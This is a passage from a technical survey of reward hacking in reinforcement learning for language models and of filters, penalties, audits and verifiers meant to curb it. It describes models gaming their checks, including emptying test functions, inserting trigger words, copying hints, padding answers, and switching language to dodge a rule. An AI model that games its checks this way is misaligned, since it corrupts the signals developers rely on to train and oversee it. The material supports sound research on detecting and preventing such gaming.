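| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1.0 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

In the last row, the rule ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer, yet it does much better than the reward model alone. This is probably due as much to the weak reward model as to the penalty. It also helps that typical answers to school problems are often right.

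Best-of-n selection is also a lenient test, because rejecting an unusual correct answer does not lower accuracy if the rule picks a typical correct one instead. Yu and colleagues tested only selection, so their results do not show whether a policy trained with this penalty would abandon unusual methods.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A developer can also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The common form, which many GRPO runs include, is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, the reward becomes:

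reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference)

If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 100 times as likely to write a certain answer, the penalty is about 0.46. The penalty is the same whether the answer is an exploit or a better solution that the reference policy rarely found, so penalizing distance alone cannot guarantee that only exploits are removed. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference when they are confident that doing so will improve it.

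Coste and colleagues found that with a single reward model, they needed a β of 0.2 to stop true reward from falling during training, and this substantially reduced performance. With either conservative ensemble rule, a β of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance. Staying close to the reference also does not guarantee safety later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset amplified reward hacking when the models went on to train on their own new outputs.

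### A different measure of distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the usual penalty measures the wrong distance. It defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy usually encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys under normal driving. But a policy trained on it learned to block the ramps onto the motorway so that the cars already there could go faster.

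They propose two changes. The first is to compare the situations that the two policies reach, as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the policy's actions but eventually takes blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

The second is to replace KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalises large departures much more heavily. If a policy reaches a situation twice as often as the reference does, that situation contributes 0.69 to the KL average and 1 to the χ² average. If it reaches the situation 100 times as often, the contributions are 4.6 and 99. The χ² penalty is therefore a stronger barrier than KL against bizarre exploits and, equally, against rare but excellent strategies.

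The argument for χ² rests on a lower bound:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 1. If the χ² divergence is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25. A policy with that divergence might still be excellent, but the bound allows it to be worse than the reference.

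Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and insulin, these were lockdown policy in a pandemic, with a proxy that leaves out political costs; a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one; and a robot that waters tomatoes but can stand where they all appear to be watered. The table shows the median true reward, where higher is better:

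| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

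For the chatbot, which writes a single answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the change from KL to χ² matters.

The new penalty prevented hacking in all five environments. In traffic and insulin control, it kept about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic environment, it kept only 11%, and the best of the six penalties that the researchers tried kept 21%. Some of that loss may come from the proxy, which omits political costs. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

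Sometimes no penalty strength makes the best honest policy score highest. Suppose a cautious reference policy earns an observed reward of 10, the best honest policy earns 30 and an exploit earns 100, and their distances from the reference are 0, 4 and 5. The honest policy beats the reference only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 5, but it beats the exploit only if that penalty is above 70.

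In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for this problem in four gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares). In one gridworld, they found no workable penalty strength in any of ten runs, whichever distance measure they used, and in another they found one in at most 30% of runs. They compared three ready-made policies rather than training new ones with the penalty, so a compromise policy might have done better than these results suggest.

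### Forecasting what an experience would teach

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which uses unfamiliarity only to decide when to check more carefully. It works with policies that learn repeatedly from a store of past experiences. Each experience is a single step, consisting of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

1. The developer first trains a reward model and a value function, which predicts future reward, on experiences that contain no exploits.
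2. When a new experience arrives, the method compares its reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, the experience goes straight into the store.
3. If they differ, the method makes two copies of the policy and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
4. It runs both copies from the same starting points and scores them with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
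5. It admits the experience if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the environment.

In a gridworld called Box Moving, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives an extra 5 points. A copy of the agent trained on the experience of pressing the button keeps returning to it and pushes the box down. The current reward model has not learned to reward the button, so this copy scores lower and the method rejects the experience. In another version, the button is at the top and does not interfere with the task. The reward is just as surprising, but the method accepts every experience and learns the best policy.

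A simpler rule that discarded every experience with a surprising reward did not reach the best performance in Box Moving, because it also discarded useful information. This is the clearest evidence here that a filter should not reject something only because it is unfamiliar.

Opryshko and colleagues ran MCVL ten times on each of seven tasks. On all seven, its final performance was comparable to that of a policy trained on the true reward. The last column of the table shows whether a much simpler method did equally well. That method keeps the initial reward model fixed, trains on that model's predictions and admits every experience.

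| Task | Source of false reward | Fixed reward model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Button that leads the agent to push the box down | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | Forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when nobody is watching | No |
| Tomato Watering | Bucket that makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Switch that makes worthless rocks pay 10 points | Yes |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Bonus for holding the arm in one small area | Yes |
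| Ant (four-legged robot) | Sensor fault caused by hard impacts at speed | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Sensor fault when the front drops low at speed | Yes |

The forecasts were therefore unnecessary in five tasks. The comparison in Tomato Watering is also unfair, because MCVL scored its forecasts with a simulator that showed the tomatoes' real condition. The best evidence for the forecasts comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a fixed reward model ended below the worst run trained on the true reward.

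MCVL may still have refused some useful experiences. In HalfCheetah, its average was slightly below that of the policy trained on the true reward. The difference is within the margin of error, but Opryshko and colleagues suspect it came from occasional mistaken refusals or the restarts that follow each refusal. They also prove a limit on the harm from any one refusal. If the scores are never wrong by more than 10 points, MCVL cannot refuse an experience that would raise true performance by more than 20. Many smaller losses could still add up, and a developer would rarely know how large the scoring errors were.

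The scores become less reliable in unfamiliar situations. MCVL caught exploits less consistently when the researchers put ten supervisors in Absent Supervisor instead of one, which changed only how the environment looked. It also cannot reject an exploit that the initial reward model already rewards. The forecasts made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the three robot tasks, which used small networks. Repeating thousands of updates for each suspicious output of a large language model would take far more computation.

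### A ceiling on the exploit component

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalise particular features of an answer instead of unfamiliarity. After training from human feedback has finished, they compare the trained model's answers with those of the earlier model and build a reward function that explains the difference. They then split this reward into many small features. Those that are unusually active in a set of known exploits form the exploit component, and the rest form the clean component.

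One version of the method trains the model further to maximise the clean component while holding the average exploit component below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. The penalty on the exploit component grows when the average is above the ceiling and shrinks when it is below. If the average was originally 2.0 and the ceiling is 0.3, a single answer can still have an exploit component of 1.0, provided the others are low enough to keep the average below 0.3. This leaves some room for good answers that contain a suspicious feature.

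The researchers tested this on a model that had learned to refuse too many requests. Refusing a harmless request is the exploit here, and refusing a harmful one is genuine behaviour, so the results show both kinds of mistake:

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Exploit component ignored | 10.8% | 90.8% |
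| Exploit component subtracted | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Ceiling on exploit component | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The KL penalty reduced both good and bad refusals, while all three targeted methods removed more of the bad ones and kept the good ones. Subtracting the exploit component worked as well as the ceiling, so most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right features. The ceiling mainly saves the developer from choosing the size of the penalty.

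Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits to find those features. A new kind of exploit could therefore remain in the clean component, and penalties on unfamiliar behaviour are meant to catch it. A useful feature can also end up in the exploit component if it is common in the labelled examples. In a test on padded answers, one group of exploit features corresponded to unnecessary caveats. A medical answer that needs several warnings might activate the same features.

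## Why the trade-off recurs

Although a checker for fractions and a veto on garbled lettering have little in common, both affect training only through the rewards they assign, so their mistakes can be analysed in the same way. One recent mathematical result predicts how fast a policy learns from a verifier that sometimes accepts bad work and sometimes rejects good work. Another shows that no method relying only on the verifier's verdicts is guaranteed to remove exploits without also losing good work.

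### How the Youden index sets the pace

Rad and colleagues start with a policy whose outputs for one prompt are either good or bad. Let p be the share that are bad, ρ₁ the wrongful rejection rate and ρ₀ the rate at which the verifier accepts bad outputs. A good output earns an average reward of 1 − ρ₁ and a bad one earns ρ₀, so the expected reward is:

(1 − p)(1 − ρ₁) + pρ₀ = (1 − ρ₁) − Jp

J is the Youden index, 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀. If the verifier rejects 10% of good outputs and accepts 20% of bad ones, J is 0.7. Cutting the share of bad outputs from 80% to 50% then raises the expected reward from 0.34 to 0.55. If J were zero, changing that share would not affect the expected reward, and if J were negative, producing more bad outputs would raise it.

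GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantages of good and bad outputs differ by J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, this gives:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The last two factors make learning slow when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier, but p still eventually falls towards zero.

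A stricter filter raises J only if it lowers ρ₀ by more than it raises ρ₁. If it stops another 10% of bad outputs but also rejects another 15% of good ones, J falls by 0.05.

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. A test suite judged each program, and the training code then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows the average result of five runs for each setting:

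| Good programs rejected | Bad programs accepted | J | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |

Learning changed direction at a J of zero, as predicted. At a J of 0.3, rejecting good work did less harm than accepting bad work. Rad and colleagues relate this difference to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula favours the verifier that never rejects good work, and that verifier did worse here.

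The model's prediction for early training fits better. The next table gives J/σ, the difference in average advantage between good and bad outputs, at three stages:

| Share of bad outputs | Perfect verifier | Verifier that rejects 70% of good outputs | Verifier that accepts 70% of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 2.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 13% | 2.97 | 0.68 | 1.55 |

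When good outputs are rare, an accepted output stands out much more if the verifier never accepts bad ones. The runs probably stayed near the first row, because even the best model solved only 21% of new problems. The real difference should be smaller than the table suggests, because groups in which every output is rejected produce no update. If all problems were equally hard, the overly strict verifier would reject all eight outputs in about 73% of groups at that stage. According to this model, strictness does the least harm while the policy is weak and more as it improves.

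The runs covered the training problems only twice, so they cannot show that policies with imperfect verifiers eventually catch up. They also used no KL penalty. The model predicts that with a KL penalty, training settles where the reward balances the pull towards the starting policy, and that a lower J leaves more bad outputs at that point. An imperfect verifier would then lower final performance as well as slow learning.

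J also doesn't account for differences between policies. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was 0.4, for which the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

Even a perfect verifier may not preserve every good method. When Rad and colleagues extend their model to several good methods, the one most common at the start gradually displaces the others. A filter that penalises one good method slightly more than another could therefore determine which survives.

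### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

The J model treats all good outputs alike and all bad outputs alike, so the verifier's mistakes are random within each group. Real filters make systematic mistakes that depend on some feature of the output, such as its format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the error rates during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of mistake on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact checker and added one type of error at a time. After 500 training steps, they tested each model on 500 new sums:

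| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
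| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting a common format did almost no lasting harm, because the policies soon switched to another format.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage. The checker that allowed near misses was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. Rewards within groups then barely differed, so progress stopped.

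The two trigger words had different effects because of what the policies wrote around them. "Certainly" introduced a mostly correct solution, while "Python" came with code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result. Rewarding "Python" therefore also rewarded a bad way of doing calculations.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing a phrase would have under the exact checker. It is positive if those outputs are better than average. They trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

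| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Whether an exploit takes over depends partly on how often the policy already produces it. The policy rarely used "let me verify", and training on correct answers made it rarer still, so the loophole did no harm. It used "reason step by" more often and ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and the same faulty checker did not visibly harm it.

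These results show that a developer can't fully rely on a J measured before training. The checker that accepted "python" made few mistakes at first, yet training with it ruined the policy. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This checker had a higher J because it initially accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected no more correct ones. The policies still ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the one-sided tolerance taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

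A filter does not always have to catch every exploit. When "python" earned undeserved reward only half the time, the policies ignored it and learned almost normally. At 80%, learning was much slower, but neither policy collapsed completely.

### How policies escape wrongful rejection

Egashira and colleagues also tested an extreme form of wrongful rejection, in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected almost all correct answers, so J was close to zero. The policies still learned to do the sums because they found ways around the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the program that identified the language.

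Egashira and colleagues classify this as a delay because accuracy eventually rose. But a user who asks a question in English now gets an answer in Chinese or one padded with repeated words, a serious problem that their accuracy score does not measure. A wrongful rejection can therefore look temporary if accuracy is the only measure, even when it has permanently changed how the policy works.

The policy can escape only if the filter accepts some other form of good work. If the filter rejects every answer in a domain, all the rewards there are zero and the policy gets no signal to improve. Egashira and colleagues conclude that progress in that domain can at best plateau. They did not test this experimentally, but it follows directly from the GRPO formula.

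A wrongful rejection can block an exploit by accident. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English trigger word, and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

### Why the training record is not enough

Error rates measured in advance can mislead, and a developer cannot, in general, find exploits by studying the training run itself instead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a developer who can use every prompt, output and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The developer may adjust each update in any way based on this record, but gets no other information about which outputs are correct.

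The proof needs only two answers, A and B, that the verifier accepts. Suppose A is correct and B is an exploit. Now swap the labels, so that B is correct and A is the exploit. The verifier accepts both answers in either case, so the training record is identical and the developer's method makes the same update. Here is one possible update:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | If A is correct | If B is correct |
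|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | More correct answers | More exploits |
| B | 30% | 25% | Fewer exploits | Fewer correct answers |

The update does what the developer wants under one labelling and the opposite under the other. Lowering the probability of both answers would reduce exploits either way, but it would also reduce correct answers. No update can reduce exploits under both labellings without also reducing correct answers. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because its verdicts are the same under both labellings. Adding randomness to the method doesn't help either.

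A similar argument applies to detection. If A and B were both correct, the record would again be the same, so a monitor that has access only to this record must raise an alarm equally often whether or not any exploits exist.

The KL penalty is also subject to this limit, because it depends only on the policy and its reference.

### What the proof assumes

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer so that they can isolate the effect of accepted exploits. The impossibility does not depend on this assumption, because allowing wrongful rejections only adds possible labellings, and the two used in the proof are still among them.

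The more important assumption is that the method must work for every labelling consistent with the verdicts. In Wong and colleagues' programming environment, one such labelling treats emptying run_tests() as the correct solution and solving the problem as the exploit. No developer would take that labelling seriously, because a program should never replace its own tests. Knowing this is outside information, and it rules out one of the two labellings that the proof needs. Moya and colleagues accept this point and say their result does not mean that every monitor fails on every task.

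The proof therefore shows that a filter can be reliably selective only if it has information beyond the verifier's verdicts, not that every filter must reject good work. Word bans, gates and anti-exploit criteria are all ways to supply that extra information.

Filters keep rejecting good work because the information they use is usually too coarse to distinguish it from gaming. For example, a rule against delegating to PyTorch, or against agreeing with a patient, rejects good work as well as exploits. To tell them apart, the filter needs more facts about the task or the output, and these are often hard to obtain.

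### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues audit a sample of accepted answers to check whether they are correct. A simple correction is to lower the probability of the exploits the audits find, which can also make correct answers less likely because all outputs share the same network. In a small simulation with a neural policy, this correction initially reduced the probability of both.

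Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of this push that would change the verifier's overall acceptance rate. If g is the ordinary update direction and h is the direction that makes the audited exploits more likely, the corrected direction is:

g − λ(h − the part of h that lies along g)

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. Every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, so if the correction lowers the probability of exploits without changing the total probability of acceptance, it must raise the probability of correct answers by the same amount. Exploits decline overall only if the correction lowers their probability by more than the ordinary update raises it.

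The guarantee requires audits that cover every exploit the policy might produce. A random sample can work if the correction still points in roughly the right direction. When the developer audits a quarter of accepted answers, each exploit found counts four times to represent the ones missed. These corrections are right on average, but individual ones are unreliable when the sample is small.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying it earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the ordinary GRPO policy's answers, but only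 2.2% were correct. With the audit correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. The audits were always right, and the exploit was simple and common from the start. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers is easy when a program can supply the labels, but if doctors had to supply them, a batch with 1,000 accepted answers would need about 250 expert judgements.

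The correction also does not protect correct answers that the verifier rejects. These answers count toward total correctness, and they may disappear faster than accepted correct answers increase. The guarantee would need a limit on that loss, which audits of accepted answers alone cannot provide because they exclude rejected answers.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler use of reliable labels: replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus. With the "python" trigger, that only slowed the collapse, and the exact checker was needed on every second step to prevent it. The policies usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so most of the useful learning came from the exact one.

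### Learning only from rejections

Sometimes a developer has no way to confirm that an output is good but can prove that some outputs are bad. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, while one that passes may have a bug the tests miss. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this asymmetry on outputs from Qwen3-4B:

| Benchmark and check | Rejected outputs that were wrong | Accepted outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught |
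|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, format and rule checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, language model looks for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The public tests for TACO, a set of programming problems, caught most wrong programs. But the model rarely solved the problems, so nearly two-thirds of the accepted programs were wrong. GRPO would reward every accepted program, including the wrong ones.

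The 100% figures follow from the assumption that each check covers only a real requirement. That assumption is reasonable for programming contests, which specify the required output exactly. It would not hold for the SWE-bench tests that reject correct patches over the wording of a message.

NOPO, the method Xu and colleagues propose, never rewards an output for being accepted. It pushes down the probability of each rejected output, and the push weakens once the output is much less likely than under a reference policy. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of accepted outputs in the group. If the check accepts 4 of 16 outputs, the 12 rejected ones get a quarter of the full push. If it accepts none, there is no update, because the policy has produced no better alternative.

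An exploit that passes the check is therefore not directly reinforced. It can still become more common, because it may gain some of the probability that the rejected outputs lose.

Xu and colleagues counted how many CodeContests problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
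| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO barely improved first attempts, while GRPO improved them far more. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's first attempts were slightly worse than before training, but with many attempts it solved problems that the other two models missed. This suggests that rewarding accepted programs concentrates the policy on a few approaches, while learning only from rejections keeps more approaches available. The extra successes are useful only if the developer can later pick out the correct program, which requires the kind of check missing during training.

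NOPO also depends heavily on the filter almost never rejecting correct outputs. GRPO can partly offset a mistaken rejection by rewarding other correct outputs in the group. NOPO gives those outputs no direct reward, so a test that accepts only one error message would push the policy away from every correct program that words the message differently.

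## What the cases share and which design choices matter

In each of the seven cases, a filter that stops a real exploit also rejects or penalises some good work:

| Case | Exploit | Filter | Genuine output lost | Loss counted? | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | Empty or stock answers that fool a model judge | Exact comparison with an answer key | Correct answers in an unexpected form | Yes: 7% to 14% on average | Second check of rejected answers |
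| Program tests | Patches that pass without fixing the bug | Stricter, more detailed tests | Correct patches that differ in an unstated detail | Partly: 55% of tasks in one collection had such tests | Stating the missing requirement |
| GPU kernels | Calling the existing library | Banned words and gates | Fast programs that leave one operation to the library | No | Applying the ban only to tasks that prohibit this |
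| Monitored training | Overwriting the tests, agreeing with a mistaken patient | Penalty from a probe or judge | Correct programs, correct agreement | Partly: 4% to 10% of innocent programs before training | Screening in place of penalties |
| Answer length | Padding | Length penalties and limits | Thorough answers, sound but unfinished reasoning | Partly: on pairs of answers | Separating length from quality, masking at short limits |
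| Writing and images | Poor work that satisfies a rubric, garbled lettering | Vetoes | Good outputs that a veto misjudges | No | Cancelling only part of the reward, and only on relevant prompts |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Outputs that a reward model overrates | Penalties on disagreement or distance | Original answers, rare good strategies | No: only final performance | Testing surprising experiences before discarding them |

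Researchers have counted wrongly rejected answers most carefully in mathematics, where it is easy to confirm that an answer was right. For GPU bans and image vetoes, the published results do not show what share of good outputs the filters reject.

### Five design choices

A narrow rule usually rejects less good work than a broad one. iCoder's delegation gate stopped rejecting valid KernelBench programs once it applied only to tasks that prohibit delegation, and limiting image vetoes to relevant prompts gained up to 7.6 points. But someone has to label where the rule applies, and those labels contain mistakes. A narrow rule can also let gaming through. For example, a kernel that only copies PyTorch's result can pass a check for whether a kernel ran.

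The more strongly a filter acts, the more harm each mistake does. iCoder's gate scored a wrongly rejected fast program below code that did not compile, while under the image veto a wrongly flagged picture kept its credit for following the prompt. In the first monitor study, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 points less than penalties did at the same accuracy. But mild penalties can fail. The monitor's penalty did not reduce cheating at all when it was halved. A full veto makes most sense when detection is nearly exact, as in the arithmetic game, where the training code could check the original problem.

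An appeal can restore lost reward if the second checker has information the first one lacks. That is why a small language model can help a rule-based mathematics checker. Asking more judges of a similar kind helps much less. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) drew judges at random from a set of eight and took a majority vote on answers to MATH-500. Increasing the number of calls from one to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The difference between these rates, the Youden index, therefore stayed at about 0.42. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

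Appeals cost money, so a developer has to decide which outputs to send. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule for a cheap check that gives each output a probability W of being correct. If a strong check costs 1, the expected costs are:

- Accept without checking: (λ₁ / α₀) × (1 − W)
- Reject without checking: (λ₂ / α₁) × W
- Send to the strong check: 1

Here α₀ and α₁ are the shares of wrong and correct outputs, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the loss from accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one. The best of the three choices is the one with the lowest loss. If half the outputs are correct, λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 1, the developer should reject when W is below 0.5, accept when it is above 0.75, and run the strong check in between. The rule works only if W is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of outputs scored 0.7 are correct. It also assumes the outputs are fixed, but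 a policy in training may learn to write wrong answers that score 0.9.

A filter can avoid rejecting some good work by abstaining when it can't judge an output reliably. iCoder's "unjudged" label keeps a broken GPU from counting against a good program, and masking keeps a policy from being penalized for reasoning that a short length limit cut off. But abstaining can also remove the penalty for bad work, as when masking is used with long limits or a policy crashes its own grader.

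Removing the loophole often rejects less good work than other ways to block gaming. Blocking access to GitHub stopped models from copying reference solutions without changing what counted as a correct patch, and running the new kernel before the reference stopped it from reusing the reference's output. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the grading programs for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. They also describe an audit of the MBPP tests, based on 16 sample programs per task, that predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of that undeserved reward, so a developer can strengthen only the weakest tests.

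This approach works best when the loophole is a fault in the environment. Padding and flattery exploit the judgement that determines the reward, so there may be no separate fault to repair.

### When a filter is worth its mistakes

A simple break-even rule can help a developer decide whether to use a filter. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a result from any of the studies. Let h be the share of rollouts that are exploits, R the filter recall, w the wrongful rejection rate, a the harm from reinforcing one exploit and b the harm from losing one genuine output. If every rollout is either an exploit or genuine, filtering pays when:

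hRa > (1 − h)wb

The left side is the harm the filter prevents and the right side is the harm it causes. For a filter that catches 90% of exploits and rejects 5% of genuine outputs, the break-even points are:

| Share of exploits | Filtering pays if a is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 times b |
| 10% | 0.5 times b |
| 40% | 0.083 times b |

When exploits make up 40% of rollouts, the filter is worth having even if losing a good output does almost 12 times as much harm as reinforcing an exploit.

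The share of exploits may be low only because the filter deters them, so h should be the share expected without it. The LeetCode policy attempted its exploit in 0.09% of answers before training. At that rate, the rule would justify a filter only if an exploit were about 62 times as harmful as a lost solution. But when the policy was trained without a filter, exploits rose to 79% of answers. A short unfiltered pilot run gives a better estimate of h, provided it lasts long enough for the policy to find the exploit.

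The two harms also change with the design. With screening, b is small if the policy has plenty of other good rollouts to learn from, but b is large if a veto always rejects the same unusual method. a should include the harm from later exploits that the first one makes more likely.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also recommend setting a detector's threshold by comparing the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed hacking. They worked with games, simulated robots and other small environments. Raising their detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased precision to about 85–90% but cut recall to 65–70%. At their balanced setting, precision was 78% and recall was 82%. Their strongest combination of countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6% and performance by 9.1%. They expect a worse trade-off outside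 simulations and suggest that some developers of safety-critical systems may settle for a 30–40% reduction in hacking to protect performance.

### Using a weak check as a vote

A check that is too unreliable to reject outputs may still be useful as one piece of evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* on mathematics problems without an answer key. In the basic method, the policy samples 64 solutions to a problem, the most common answer becomes the provisional key, and solutions that match it earn the reward. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

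Liao and colleagues add a small language model that writes Python code to recompute each answer. A solution whose answer matches the code's result gets ω votes, and every other solution gets one. Setting ω to 1 gives an ordinary majority vote. As ω grows without limit, the method becomes a hard filter in which only verified solutions count.

Two invented groups of ten solutions show the difference. In group A, six solutions give the same wrong answer and four are right, and the check passes one of the wrong solutions and two of the right ones. In group B, eight are right and two are wrong, but the check passes only one solution, which is wrong.

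| Rule | Group A, right to wrong | Group B, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 to 6, wrong answer wins | 8 to 2, right answer wins |
| Five votes if verified | 12 to 10, right answer wins | 8 to 6, right answer wins |
| Only verified solutions | 2 to 1, right answer wins | 0 to 1, wrong answer wins |

The weighted vote can correct a popular mistake in group A without letting one bad verdict overrule eight correct solutions in group B.

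In the experiments, only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed the check were correct. The weighted vote still beat the majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain, from 15.8% to 20.8%, was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. A weight of 2 worked almost as well as 5, while hard filtering made results worse.

A checker can be too weak to help. With a 0.5-billion-parameter checker, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for the majority vote. That model often copied the proposed answer into a print statement or wrote code that did not run. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends dropping such checkers even from a weighted vote. For example, a checker that accepts 99% of answers when only half are correct adds little except noise.

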